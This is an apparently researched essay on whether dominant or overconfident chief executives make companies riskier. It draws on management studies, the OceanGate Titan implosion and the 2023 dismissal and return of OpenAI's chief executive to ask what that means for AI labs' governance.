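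The research closest to the AI industry is *It's all about me* (2007), in which Arijit Chatterjee and Donald Hambrick studied 111 chief executives of computer hardware and software companies between 1992 and 2004. Those who scored higher for narcissism changed strategy more, and made more and larger acquisitions. Their companies had bigger wins and bigger losses but did about as well on average as the others. According to an American Management Association article, Chatterjee and Hambrick suspected that the computer industry was unusually forgiving and that such leaders might do worse in more stable businesses. Given the doubts about the narcissism index, the finding about swings in performance is the most open to reverse causation, in which the swings affected the narcissism scores.

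Overconfident chief executives can also take less risk. Companies tend to gamble more when they are falling short of a target, and Schumacher and colleagues argue that an overconfident leader may not notice the shortfall. In their model, performance is the sum of outside conditions and the leader's ability. Suppose the target is 10, conditions will probably contribute 6 and the leader's ability contributes 2. A realistic leader expects 8 and might try something bold to close the gap, while one who overrates their ability at 5 expects 11 and carries on as before.

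Their data on 847 American manufacturers from 1992 to 2014 fitted this prediction. The data also fitted the opposite prediction for companies near bankruptcy, where overconfident chief executives responded to bad results by taking more risk than others did. A likely reason is that realistic leaders switch to protecting the company's survival while overconfident ones keep chasing the target. This suggests two problems for a lab. An overconfident leader might see no need to change course when a safety programme is falling behind, and might gamble when money is running out.

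### Power and extreme results

Even a leader with no unusual traits makes mistakes, and the leader's power affects how many of them the company acts on. Suppose a chief executive approves 90% of good projects and 20% of bad ones. If a second executive of equal skill must independently agree, the company approves 81% of good projects and 4% of bad ones.

- Good projects that go ahead: 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%
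- Bad projects that go ahead: 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%

The company loses a few good projects and avoids most of the bad ones. If the second executive always defers to the first, the figures go back to 90% and 20%, so requiring a second signature helps little unless the second executive judges projects independently.

In *Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance*, Adams, Almeida and Ferreira (2005) predicted that companies with powerful chief executives would have more variable results, and tested this on 336 large American companies from 1992 to 1999. They treated a chief executive as more powerful if that person had founded the company, was the only manager on the board, or combined the main job titles, such as chairman and president.

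Companies' average monthly share returns, adjusted for market movements, varied about twice as much among the fifth of companies with the most powerful chief executives as among the fifth with the least powerful, with standard deviations of 1.4% and 0.7%. The best and worst performers were both in the high-power group.

Founder status had the most consistent effect. After allowing for company size, age, industry and the chief executive's shareholding, Adams and colleagues found that having a founder in charge increased the typical gap between actual and expected monthly returns by 18.5%. A separate test found that it increased the variation in each company's returns over time by about 22%. Combining job titles by itself made little difference to share returns.

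The three measures of power affected how much share returns varied only in industries where managers had discretion, and had virtually no effect in those that left them little, such as utilities and oil refining. Frontier labs face less regulation than utilities and sell more differentiated products, so their leaders probably have more discretion, although their dependence on outside capital limits it, as Lévesque's comparison of the labs suggested.

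Unpredictable companies might keep founders in charge for longer, which would produce the same pattern even if power had no effect. Adams and colleagues ran further tests and concluded that their evidence is consistent with power affecting performance. That seems reasonable, but nobody can assign founders to companies at random. The pattern also may not hold for every kind of decision. Some evidence suggests that powerful chief executives narrow the range of outcomes in mergers by avoiding the worst deals.

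Leaders can also easily get too much credit or blame. Board Agenda (2021) reported that Bris and Zargari attribute only about 2% of the variation in companies' share returns to their chief executives. The effect could still be larger for the few who have unusual power, because the 2% is an average that includes all the executives who have little. Still, the finding is a good reason to doubt any account in which one person's character explains everything a company did.

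A chief executive's power may also benefit the company. Zheng, a researcher at Oxford's Saïd Business School, found that boards were less likely to dismiss powerful chief executives in uncertain times, and that these executives performed better without receiving more pay. Zheng's possible explanations are that powerful leaders can act quickly and that they are more willing to share information with the board, perhaps because they are less likely to be dismissed over bad news. If they do share more for that reason, making a founder easier to dismiss could leave the directors less informed. However, the evidence concerns company performance, and a founder might still keep quiet about a risk that threatened a product launch.

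### Does overconfidence help the company?

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, suggest that companies with overconfident chief executives do slightly better overall, even if those executives overpay for acquisitions.

*CEO overconfidence and firm performance* (Miao, Coombs and colleagues, 2023) combined 50 samples and found an average correlation of 0.13 between chief executives' overconfidence and their companies' performance, after correcting for measurement error. This is a small correlation. If companies were split in half by their chief executive's overconfidence, then on standard assumptions about 54% of the more overconfident half would perform above the median, compared with 46% of the other half.

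Miao and colleagues estimate that the true correlation between overconfidence and performance varies widely, from −0.07 to 0.32 in the middle 80% of settings. If those values follow a bell curve, overconfidence goes with worse performance in roughly one setting in five. Only two of the 50 samples came from high-technology industries, and the correlation there was 0.03, not statistically distinguishable from zero. The meta-analysis therefore provides very little evidence about companies resembling AI labs.

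Some of the positive average may come from the option measure of overconfidence, which selects chief executives whose company's share price has risen. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Miao and colleagues found no significant difference between results from the option measure and those from other measures. Good results could also make a chief executive more confident, and a correlation does not show which came first.

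*Nothing Ventured, Nothing Gained* (2022) covers more studies (199) and also finds that overconfidence is good for performance on average, partly because overconfident chief executives take more strategic risks and those risks tend to benefit the company. The relationship is generally stronger where managers have more discretion. This is probably the best evidence against treating overconfidence as a simple defect, but it also supports the claim that overconfident leaders take more risk, particularly when they are free to do so. These findings are compatible with worrying about an overconfident founder at an AI lab, because the worry is about risks that benefit the company but fall on other people.

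The effect also varies between countries, although researchers disagree about why. Miao and colleagues found a stronger correlation in countries with more assertive cultures (0.15) than in less assertive ones (0.05). *Governance beyond borders* (Agarwal, Edacherian and colleagues, 2025) examined 116 results and emphasises national differences in governance, board effectiveness and shareholder protection. Countries differ in both culture and law, so comparisons between them can't easily separate the two. If governance is the reason, a company might be able to get the benefits of a confident leader with fewer drawbacks by improving its board.

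### Are founders more overconfident than hired executives?

Founders are probably overconfident on average. Starting a company usually means accepting poor odds, so it attracts people who rate their chances highly. Schumacher and colleagues cite evidence that overconfident people are more likely to become entrepreneurs and to start new businesses after repeated failures. They also cite Lee, Hwang and Chen (2017), who found that founders were typically very overconfident and remained so long after their companies went public.

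Lee, Hwang and Chen relied on the option measure, which may be less suitable for founders than for hired managers. A founder might keep options out of loyalty, or because selling shares would alarm employees and investors. Founders of successful companies also have some reason to be confident, because they have already been right about something many people doubted. strategy+business' *The Line between Confidence and Hubris* (2017) says that justified and excessive confidence can usually be told apart "only after the damage is done".

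In the sample that Adams and colleagues studied, founder-led companies earned about 1.7 percentage points more on their assets than otherwise similar companies, when the average return was 5.4%. However, the researchers chose companies from the 1998 Fortune 500 list and looked back to 1992, so a company that collapsed in 1995 could not appear in the data. If founder-led companies fail more often than others, the average overstates how well they do. The missing failures should also make the spread of results look narrower than it was, which strengthens the finding about variability.

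None of this justifies a conclusion about a particular founder, because the average differences are modest and many founders will be more realistic than the typical hired executive.

### Can a board restrain an overconfident chief executive?

Kolasinski and Li (2011), in *Can strong boards and trading experience help CEOs make better decisions*, tested this with their own measure of overconfidence. They identified chief executives who would soon buy their own company's shares, only for those shares to do worse than those of similar-sized companies, which suggests that the executives had overrated the company. Because buying shares takes a deliberate decision, the measure doesn't mistake procrastination for overconfidence, but it does include some executives who were merely unlucky.

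Kolasinski and Li found that overconfident chief executives made more acquisitions than others, but the effect was weaker at companies with four to 12 directors, most of them independent. These boards did not reduce acquisitions by executives who had profited from buying shares. Kolasinski and Li conclude that strong boards help overconfident leaders avoid honest mistakes without hindering those whose confidence is justified.

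The directors might simply have rejected the worst proposals, which overconfident executives made more often, without being good judges of character. That would be encouraging for AI labs, since it's easier for directors to examine a decision than to assess a founder's personality. But companies with strong boards might also have differed in other ways. The result held when Kolasinski and Li allowed for several company characteristics that tend to go with a strong board, which reduces this concern without removing it.

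A board that a founder controls may be a weaker check on risk. PsyPost's *How narcissistic CEOs steer boardroom conversations toward risk taking* describes research on 197 chief executives which suggests that narcissistic leaders influence the board's discussion, so the board may approve a risky plan without being overruled. That study measured narcissism with the disputed index of photographs, press releases and pay. The Ladders, a careers site, reports more hopeful research in which experienced directors with considerable power helped overconfident chief executives succeed. Directors whom a founder can replace at will lack that power, even if they are experienced.

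Who nominates the directors may matter less than expected. Adams and colleagues found no relationship between a chief executive's involvement in choosing directors and the variability of the company's results. They suggest this is because outside directors depend on the chief executive for information regardless of who chose them. An independent board could still fail to stop a dangerous release if everything it knew about the model came from a chief executive who wanted to release it.

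Experience can also restrain overconfidence. The chief executives Kolasinski and Li studied showed less of it in later acquisitions, once the losses on their own shares were clear. But a personal trading loss comes quickly and is hard to explain away. Schumacher and colleagues cite a study by Chen, Crossland and Luo (2015) in which overconfident chief executives were slow to improve their profit forecasts even after getting them wrong. Feedback about AI safety may be even less likely to correct overconfidence, because a leader who releases a risky model and sees no disaster may become more confident, even if the decision was bad and the company was lucky.

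### Returns to shareholders and harm to other people

Nearly all of this research assesses decisions by their effect on the company, usually through profits or share prices, which can rise while other people bear the losses. Suppose a lab would earn $200 million by releasing a model that has a 2% chance of causing $20 billion of damage, of which the company would pay $2 billion. The company would expect to profit from the release because its expected share of the damage is $40 million, but the total expected damage is $400 million.

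- Expected result for shareholders: $200 million − 2% × $2 billion = a gain of $160 million
- Expected result once all the damage counts: $200 million − 2% × $20 billion = a loss of $200 million

A researcher would see the bold decision pay off in 98 cases out of 100, and shareholders would come out ahead on average even after counting the two disasters. Overconfidence could therefore correlate positively with performance even if many of the decisions were bad for everyone else.

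The acquisition studies measure losses to shareholders, which are not necessarily losses to society. When a chief executive overpays for a company, most of the excess goes to its sellers. The buyer's shareholders have good reason to object, but the deal may injure nobody. Injury and accident records are more relevant to a lab's safety because they measure harm to people who had no part in the decision.

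## Do dominant leaders make companies less safe?

Injury and accident records suggest that power increases a leader's effect on safety, which can be good or bad depending on the leader's existing inclinations. Experiments give a more general reason to worry, because people with power tend to take less advice and the people around them tend to say less.

### Overconfidence and accidents at work

Two groups of finance researchers have reached opposite conclusions about whether workplaces are more dangerous under overconfident chief executives. *Does CEO overconfidence affect workplace safety?* (Chen, Ofosu and colleagues, 2023) found higher injury rates under these executives. The link was stronger at companies that kept more decisions at headquarters and had higher staff turnover, and weaker where unions had a bigger presence and corporate governance was more effective. Further tests suggested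 that heavier workloads and a poor safety culture explained the link.

In the working paper *Safety First! Overconfident CEOs and Reduced Workplace Accidents* (2018, updated 2021), Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and colleagues found fewer workplace accidents at companies with overconfident CEOs. They reasoned that these CEOs expect too much from their investments and so spend more on equipment and research. Newer machines tend to be safer, so workers benefit even if the company didn't buy the machines for safety.

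Their data, from 1992 to 2015, fit this explanation fairly well. The effect appeared in accident-prone industries such as mining and manufacturing but not in safer ones, and it was weaker at companies that spent little on research or equipment. It also appeared only at companies that were relatively short of cash, where other executives would have cut spending. This counts against the objection that the safer companies might simply have been richer. That objection arises because the option-based measure of overconfidence tends to pick out executives at companies whose share price has risen.

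The two papers may be measuring different things. Chen and colleagues studied injury rates, while Banerjee and colleagues counted accidents, which averaged 0.22 per company per year. Large companies have far more injuries than that, so the count must leave out most everyday strains and falls. Both findings could be right if new equipment prevented some rare, serious accidents while heavier workloads caused more ordinary injuries, but that is only a guess.

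If only one of the two papers is right, it is more likely to be Chen and colleagues', which has been peer reviewed. The working paper also gives inconsistent figures for the size of its effect. For companies short of cash, the reduction in accidents is 14 percentage points in the introduction but 2.9% in the results section. For all companies, the results section gives a reduction of about 2.4%, which would mean roughly one fewer accident every 190 years for the average company.

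Chen and colleagues' explanation is also easier to apply to an AI lab. A founder who is sure that a model is safe might set a release date that leaves testers four days to do three weeks' work. The benefits of new equipment may carry over less well. A new factory machine often does the same job as the old one with better guards, but a new AI model usually does more than the last one did, so spending more on models could add hazards. Staff might benefit if an overconfident founder were as keen to spend on security and monitoring as on models.

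Chen and colleagues found additional harm from overconfident executives, while Banerjee and colleagues found additional benefit, but both effects were smaller where unions were strong. The benefit also shrank after 2002, when the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and new stock exchange rules made American boards more independent. Constraints on chief executives seem to reduce their influence on safety, whether good or bad.

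### Power in the hands of a careful leader

If constraints can weaken a leader's good influence, power should strengthen it. Concordia University's *CEOs who have lived through natural disasters tend to prioritize safer workplaces* describes a study that found this. Michel Magnan, Yetaotao Qiu and Yu Wang looked at more than 500 chief executives of large American companies between 2002 and 2011. They identified the counties where the executives had lived between the ages of five and 15, and how much damage natural disasters had done there. They counted the tenth of executives whose counties had suffered the most damage as having had an early traumatic experience.

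Those executives' companies had about 24% fewer injuries per hour worked. In an article for Claims Journal, an insurance publication, the researchers wrote that the difference was largest where the chief executive had more power relative to the board, where unions were weaker, and where the company was under intense pressure to meet earnings targets. The companies were also more likely to invest in health and safety programmes and to ease excessive workloads, the opposite of what Chen and colleagues found under overconfident executives.

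According to Magnan, a weak chief executive will back down when the board objects that safety costs too much, while a powerful one who believes in safety will "charge ahead anyway". The finding is the best statistical evidence that founder control could protect safety, but it depends on very few people. A tenth of 500 executives is 50, and dividing those by power leaves perhaps 25 in each group.

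Nor should boards select chief executives for their childhood experience of disaster. Bernile and Rau's *What doesn't kill you will only make you more risk-loving* found that chief executives who had been through fatal disasters without seeing the worst consequences ran their companies more aggressively, while those who had seen the worst were more conservative. The University of Essex's *CEOs who survived childhood disasters take bigger risks with debt* (2025) reports that companies led by such executives had 19.3% less bank debt than their peers and more publicly traded debt, which the researchers attributed to a preference for autonomy and a lower tolerance for outside monitoring. The experience that makes a leader protective of workers might also make that leader dislike being checked.

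In *Are Employees Safer When the CEO Looks Greedy?*, O’Sullivan, Zolotoy and colleagues found that workplaces were safer under chief executives whom others would see as greedy. They suggest that these executives know how harshly people will judge them after an accident. If so, fear of blame can sometimes lead executives to protect workers even when their character would not. A founder whom nobody can dismiss has less to fear, though they could still lose their reputation.

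### Lawsuits and expert advice

Lawsuits are another sign that a company may have harmed someone, but a rather poor one, because companies also sue each other over patents and contracts. In *See You in Court*, O'Reilly, Doerr and Chatman (2018) studied 32 large American technology companies. They asked 250 employees, about eight per company, to rate on a seven-point scale how well words such as "arrogant", "boastful" and "self-centered" described their chief executive, rather than use the disputed index of photographs and pay.

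They then counted the legal cases in each company's annual report. Each extra point of narcissism was associated with about 65% more cases, after adjusting for company size, product type and the chief executive's tenure. Because the sample had so few companies, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 114%. Each extra point was also associated with cases lasting five to seven months longer (the paper gives two different figures).

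Neither having a founder as chief executive nor having an independent chair made a significant difference. But a sample of 32 is too small to detect any but very large differences, so the result for independent chairs does not show that governance doesn't help.

O'Reilly and colleagues also ran experiments to find out why narcissistic leaders might end up in court. In one, 104 people recruited online played a chief executive deciding whether to launch a product. A lawyer told some of them that the chance of a lawsuit was 20% and others that it was 80%. Narcissism made no difference at 20%, but at 80% more narcissistic participants were more likely to launch. In a second experiment, with 100 people, more narcissistic participants were less likely to settle a lawsuit they had an 80% chance of losing. In both experiments, more narcissistic participants rated experts in general as less credible.

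The payments in the first experiment make it harder to read this as evidence that narcissistic people make worse decisions. Participants earned $1 if they cancelled the launch, $5 if they launched and avoided a lawsuit, and $0.20 if they launched and faced one.

- Average payment for launching at 20% risk: 0.8 × $5 + 0.2 × $0.20 = $4.04
- Average payment for launching at 80% risk: 0.2 × $5 + 0.8 × $0.20 = $1.16

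Launching paid slightly more on average even at 80% risk, so someone who knew the payments, believed the lawyer and cared only about the average would have launched. The experiment therefore suggests that narcissistic people tolerate more risk, but it is weaker evidence that they misjudge it. This distinction may not matter much for a lab, because a founder who understands a risk can still accept it when most of the harm would fall on other people.

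### How power silences disagreement

ISHN's *New research links CEO behavior to workplace safety culture, injuries* summarises a study that found chief executives affect injuries indirectly, through the senior managers and supervisors who set the company's attitude to safety. A leader's power could therefore do harm by changing what these people are willing to say and what the leader hears from them.

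Kelly See and colleagues tested the first possibility in four studies, reported in *The Detrimental Effects of Power on Confidence, Advice Taking, and Accuracy* (2011). In one, professionals rated their own power and confidence, and their co-workers rated how willing they were to take advice. In others, participants made an estimate, received advice and could then change their answer. In two of these, the researchers varied how much power participants had. More powerful participants took less advice, partly because they were more confident in their own judgement. In the fourth study, their final answers were also less accurate.

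Researchers usually measure advice-taking by how far people move towards the advice. If a founder thinks a test will take 100 days, an engineer says 140, and the founder settles on 110, the founder has moved 10 of the 40 days and given the advice a weight of 25%. If the two are equally good at estimating and their errors are unrelated, giving both estimates equal weight would cut the founder's typical error by about 29%, while giving the engineer's estimate a weight of only 10% would cut it by about 9%. A founder who judges risks as well as anyone else can therefore still lose accuracy by giving advice too little weight.

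*When Power Makes Others Speechless* (2013), by Leigh Tost, Francesca Gino and Richard Larrick, reports three studies of how leaders' power affects their teams. When formal leaders felt more powerful, they talked more, team members saw them as less open and shared less, and the teams performed worse. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers reminded leaders that everyone on the team had something to contribute. This suggests that a leader can keep formal power without silencing people. But it would be unwise to rely heavily on these results, because Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 after finding research misconduct in four other papers. Gino denies the misconduct.

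These tasks were short and nobody's life depended on them, so mountaineering is a harsher test. Eric Anicich, Roderick Swaab and Adam Galinsky studied 30,625 climbers from 56 countries on 5,104 Himalayan expeditions in *Hierarchical Cultural Values Predict Success and Mortality in High-Stakes Teams* (2015). Expeditions from countries with more hierarchical cultures got more climbers to the summit, but more of their climbers died.

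The pattern appeared only in group expeditions. If climbers from these countries were simply more daring, it should also have appeared among solo climbers. In a separate survey, expert climbers from 27 countries expected teams with a hierarchical culture to coordinate better, but also expected their members to feel less safe speaking up and to share less information.

The study measured national values, not the power of each expedition's leader, so it is only indirect evidence about dominant executives. Still, it gives a plausible reason why powerful leaders might produce more extreme results. A team that follows orders quickly will do well as long as the orders are right, but the same habit can be fatal if the weather turns and only the most junior climber has noticed.

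### The loss of the *Titan*

OceanGate, a private company in Washington state, had many of these problems at once. It charged customers up to $250,000 for a dive to the wreck of the *Titanic* in *Titan*, a submersible with an unusual carbon-fibre hull. On June 18, 2023, the hull collapsed about 3,350 metres down and killed all five people aboard, including the pilot, Stockton Rush, who was OceanGate's co-founder and chief executive.

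The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) attributes the implosion of the Titan submersible primarily to OceanGate's failure to follow established engineering practice in design, testing and maintenance. It also lists the company's habit of firing people, or threatening to, as a direct cause, because this discouraged staff from raising safety concerns.

#### Rush and the board

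Rush was also the board's secretary, the chief pilot and the main investor. The company's manual called for a director of safety, but the investigators could not find anyone who had held the job, and several employees thought of Rush as the safety officer by default. A mission director was supposed to have the authority to cancel an unsafe dive, but reported to Rush. During a dive in 2021, the mission director repeatedly told Rush to drop a tray of weights so that the submersible could surface. Rush, who had no spare tray and did not want to lose this one, proposed waiting on the sea floor for up to 24 hours instead. The crew eventually released the weights without losing the tray.

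OceanGate's bylaws put the board in charge of the company. The board had six members at the time of the accident and met regularly, but Rush controlled most of the information that reached it. One director, a retired Coast Guard admiral who still considered Rush a hero, told the investigators that he could not remember ever receiving a copy of the bylaws, or any director ever objecting to anything at a meeting. OceanGate had advertised his regulatory expertise, but he said that he had none and had repeatedly told Rush so.

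The investigators concluded that the board existed mostly to make the company look credible, and that Rush had deliberately sidelined it. He achieved this executive dominance without needing a special class of shares. The directors had the legal authority to ask for the test results but did not use it.

#### The warnings

In January 2018, OceanGate's director of marine operations inspected the first *Titan* and listed 26 components that needed correction or further attention. The next day he met Rush and other managers for two hours and argued for more tests of the hull. Rush recorded the meeting, and on the recording he describes the director's idea of the right way to work as "fundamentally opposite of the approach that I want to take". The company fired the director four days later.

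He complained to the federal workplace safety agency that this was retaliation, and OceanGate sued him. The agency had a backlog and never began its investigation, and its email about the case did not reach the intended Coast Guard official. He withdrew the complaint that December. Meanwhile, more than 20 people from the submersible industry had signed a letter urging Rush to follow normal safety practices, and Rush phoned the organiser to complain.

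In April 2019, an experienced submersible operator heard loud cracking during a test dive and warned Rush that the hull might fail. Rush continued the tests. OceanGate's director of engineering then reviewed data from the hull's sensors and refused to approve that year's *Titanic* expedition. An inspection in May found a large crack. OceanGate cancelled the expedition, told customers that the problem was the support ship, and later replaced the hull.

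It also fired the director of engineering. By the director's account, Rush said that two board members thought the company should have known about the damage and that someone had to take the blame, and Rush made clear that it would not be him.

The second hull also showed warning signs. In July 2022, passengers heard a loud bang as *Titan* neared the surface, and on later dives the sensors showed that the hull was behaving differently under pressure. OceanGate had the data but did not plot it in a way that would have revealed the change. When a contractor raised the passengers' worries and her own, a manager told her she had a bad attitude, and the company sent her home early.

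OceanGate's last director of engineering testified that he left in early 2023 because the company was compromising safety too much. Rush did not replace him. The investigators believed Rush left the job empty so that nobody could block the next expedition.

#### Was it Rush's character or the lack of anyone to stop him?

Rush's leadership and the lack of challenge to it probably both mattered, but the events of 2019 and 2023 suggest that the lack of challenge was decisive. Rush was chief executive both times, and both times the sensors had recorded signs of damage. In 2019, an engineer whose approval Rush needed refused to give it and the expedition did not go ahead, but there was no such engineer in 2023.

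The comparison is imperfect because a visible crack is harder to dismiss than a change in sensor readings, and because the company was in worse financial trouble in 2023. It had asked employees to go without pay temporarily, hired a cheaper support ship, and left *Titan* outdoors and uncovered for most of a Canadian winter. A more cautious chief executive with the same debts might also have taken risks to save money.

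Rush lent OceanGate $1.85 million in the year before the accident and was aboard when the hull failed, but having so much to lose did not make him careful enough. Similarly, a large stake in Viacom did not seem to stop its chief executive from overpaying for Paramount.

Another official investigation, by the American transport accident agency, the NTSB (2025), put less emphasis on Rush. The main safety issues it identified were poor engineering, flawed analysis of the sensor data, a failure to tell rescue services about the expedition, and weak guidance and regulation. These findings are compatible with the Coast Guard's, since a poor analysis is more dangerous if everyone who might have corrected it has gone. But the hull failed for physical reasons, and a more open company with the same design could also have lost a submersible.

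The U.S. Coast Guard's *Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible* (2025) describes 17 recommendations, including wider safety requirements for submersibles, more staff to oversee new designs, and better cooperation between the agencies that handle whistleblowers' complaints. Those it describes are also for governments and regulators, and none would change how a company chooses its directors.

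### The disasters that did not happen

A case like this shows how a dominant leader can contribute to a disaster, but not how often that happens. Suppose that 1,000 companies do dangerous work, that 300 of them have dominant leaders, and that every company has the same 1% chance of a disaster. About three disasters will occur at companies with dominant leaders and seven at the others. If the three become famous as stories about arrogant founders and people blame the seven on faulty equipment, dominant leaders will seem dangerous even though they made no difference to the risk.

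Ignored warnings can mislead in the same way, because they may be almost as common at companies that did not have disasters. Suppose managers had dismissed a serious warning at nine of the ten companies that had disasters. They might also have dismissed one at 850 of the 990 companies that did not.

- Disaster companies with a dismissed warning: 9 ÷ 10 = 90%
- Other companies with a dismissed warning: 850 ÷ 990 = 86%

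Nobody would know about the 850 companies where nothing went wrong, because they would not be the subject of nine days of public hearings. After an accident, former employees also have reason to remember having been worried. In OceanGate's case, the written inspection report and the recording of the meeting are valuable because they date from five years before the accident.

Looking only at successes would be just as misleading. By the 2023 season, *Titan*'s second hull had reached the depth of the *Titanic* 13 times and come back. A study of bold founders that ended in 2022 would have counted Rush as a success. But even if every dive had carried the same risk, 13 safe dives in a row would be compatible with up to a 21% chance of disaster on each. In fact, the risk was rising because the hull was wearing out. An AI lab that has released 13 models without a catastrophe has similarly weak evidence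 that its way of making decisions is safe, particularly if each model is more capable than the last.

The better studies avoid this problem by choosing cases regardless of outcome. The Himalayan data include expeditions that everyone survived, and the injury studies include companies with good safety records. To do the same for AI labs, researchers would need to know about serious objections to releases at every lab, including objections that turned out to be mistaken, and how often the person in charge overruled them.

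## What happened when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive?

OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on November 17, 2023, and agreed to take him back four days later. This is the best-documented attempt to overrule the head of a frontier lab. Testimony in a 2026 court case has made it fairly clear who did what, but people still disagree about whether Altman had misled the board and why directors with a clear legal right to dismiss him could not make the decision last.

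### A board that had the votes

When OpenAI announced the dismissal, it explained that the board belonged to a nonprofit that governed everything the company did (OpenAI, 2023). Three of the board's six members worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, the company's president and board chair; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The three independent directors, who held no equity in OpenAI, were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University.

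On paper, few heads of AI labs have been easier to dismiss than Altman. A nonprofit has no shareholders, so OpenAI's directors could remove one another as well as the chief executive. Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023 but had no seat on the board. Altman had no special voting rights and has repeatedly said he has no direct stake in OpenAI. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports that he confirmed only an indirect interest through Y Combinator, a start-up incubator he used to run.

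A majority of six is four. Altman and Brockman were unlikely to vote for Altman's removal, so the independent directors needed Sutskever.

### Sutskever's memos

Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, a partial record of sworn testimony from October 2025, he said removing Altman had not seemed feasible until several directors left in quick succession. He had been waiting for a board majority that was "not obviously friendly" with Altman.

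Sutskever took his concerns to the independent directors, who asked him for supporting screenshots, and he sent them a 52-page memo. On its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of undermining executives and turning them against each other. Sutskever thought the directors should dismiss Altman. He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak, and he did not tell Altman because he expected him to find a way to end the discussions. He also sent the board a critical memo about Brockman.

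Much of this evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, who supplied most or all of the screenshots. Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyer, Sutskever agreed that he had not spoken to several executives whose experiences he had described. He had also repeated a damaging claim about Altman's departure from an earlier job. Murati had told him the claim after hearing it from a colleague. Sutskever said that it had not occurred to him to check with the colleague, and that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

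Relations on the board were already poor. In October 2023, Toner published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised its competitor Anthropic. He thought publishing it was close to "obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director, discussed her possible departure with Altman, and at one point supported it. Within weeks, he voted with her to remove Altman.

### Four days in November

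The board announced on the Friday that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the directors, which had made it harder for them to do their job, but it gave no examples. Murati became interim chief executive. Brockman lost the chairmanship and was supposed to stay at the company, but he quit in protest. The directors had not consulted OpenAI's largest investors, according to Fortune (2023).

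Support for the decision collapsed over the weekend. McCauley later testified that the directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". When Altman texted Murati to ask whether things were going well or badly, she replied, "Sam this is very bad." Executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. According to Sutskever, Toner answered that destroying OpenAI would be consistent with the mission. That is a coherent view for a director of a charity meant to benefit humanity, but it would not have reassured employees.

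The directors also talked to Anthropic about a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would take over OpenAI. Drew reported in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition* that Sutskever recalled Anthropic expressing excitement at first. Sutskever opposed the merger, but he recalled that the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all. He said practical obstacles ended the talks very quickly. According to the Marketing AI Institute, Toner has publicly denied arranging the call and disputed that the other directors favoured a merger.

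On Sunday the board replaced Murati, who was working to bring Altman back, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Shear had no history at OpenAI and no obvious reason to take Altman's side, but he threatened to resign unless the directors gave him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*.

Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman and Brockman, and Altman later wrote to employees that it had been "ready to welcome all of us" (Altman and Taylor, *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*). The vast majority of employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless Altman returned. Sutskever signed too, days after voting for the dismissal, and explained that he was trying to save the company from destruction (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

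The board agreed on November 21 to rehire Altman and Brockman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their seats. D'Angelo stayed, Bret Taylor, a technology executive, joined as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, also joined. Microsoft got a non-voting board observer. Altman did not regain his board seat until March 2024, after an outside review.

### The law firm's review

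Taylor and Summers formed a special committee and hired the law firm WilmerHale, whose lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. OpenAI published a six-paragraph summary of the findings. WilmerHale concluded that the board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, and not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or what the company had told investors and customers.

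WilmerHale's lawyers also criticised the board for acting quickly, without warning important partners, conducting a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. They found that the directors had not expected to destabilise the company and had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". After seeing the findings, the new board expressed full confidence in Altman and Brockman.

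News reports differed in emphasis. *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (Gerut, 2024) led with the old board's failure to foresee the upheaval or hear Altman's side. *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (OODA Loop, 2024) also quoted Taylor as saying the review found that the old board had "acted in good faith".

WilmerHale's finding that Altman's conduct did not mandate removal leaves open whether it was a good reason for removing him, because very little that a chief executive does obliges a board to dismiss them. WilmerHale also found that the board's public statement accurately described the directors' reasons, but the published summary contains no conclusion on whether Altman had in fact been less than candid.

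OpenAI also did not publish the full findings, so outsiders cannot tell whether the lawyers checked the claims in Sutskever's memo or which witnesses they believed. The lawyers reported to two directors, Taylor and Summers, who had joined the board in the deal that brought Altman back. A conclusion unfavourable to Altman would have forced them to consider undoing that deal and risking another revolt. This does not show that they influenced the result. Sutskever, who gave the lawyers an interview, testified that he knew of no reason to doubt the two directors' independence but was too removed from the process to judge the investigation itself.

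OpenAI made several changes alongside the review, including an anonymous whistleblower hotline and a stronger policy on conflicts of interest. These could help the directors learn about problems. But Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, later testified that she worried about how little safety experience the new directors had. The company dissolved her team in 2024, along with another that worked on controlling very advanced AI, according to Piedmont Exedra.

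### What Altman's colleagues said under oath

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, sued the company, Altman and Brockman in 2024, alleging that they had betrayed its nonprofit mission. The trial opened in Oakland, California, in April 2026. Musk owned a competing lab, xAI, and Altman's honesty was central to Musk's case, so his lawyers had a strong incentive to present the most damaging evidence they could find.

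Toner testified that the board dismissed Altman over a "pattern of behavior" involving his honesty, candour and resistance to oversight, rather than for any single cause. McCauley described repeated crises that she blamed on Altman's behaviour, and said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us".

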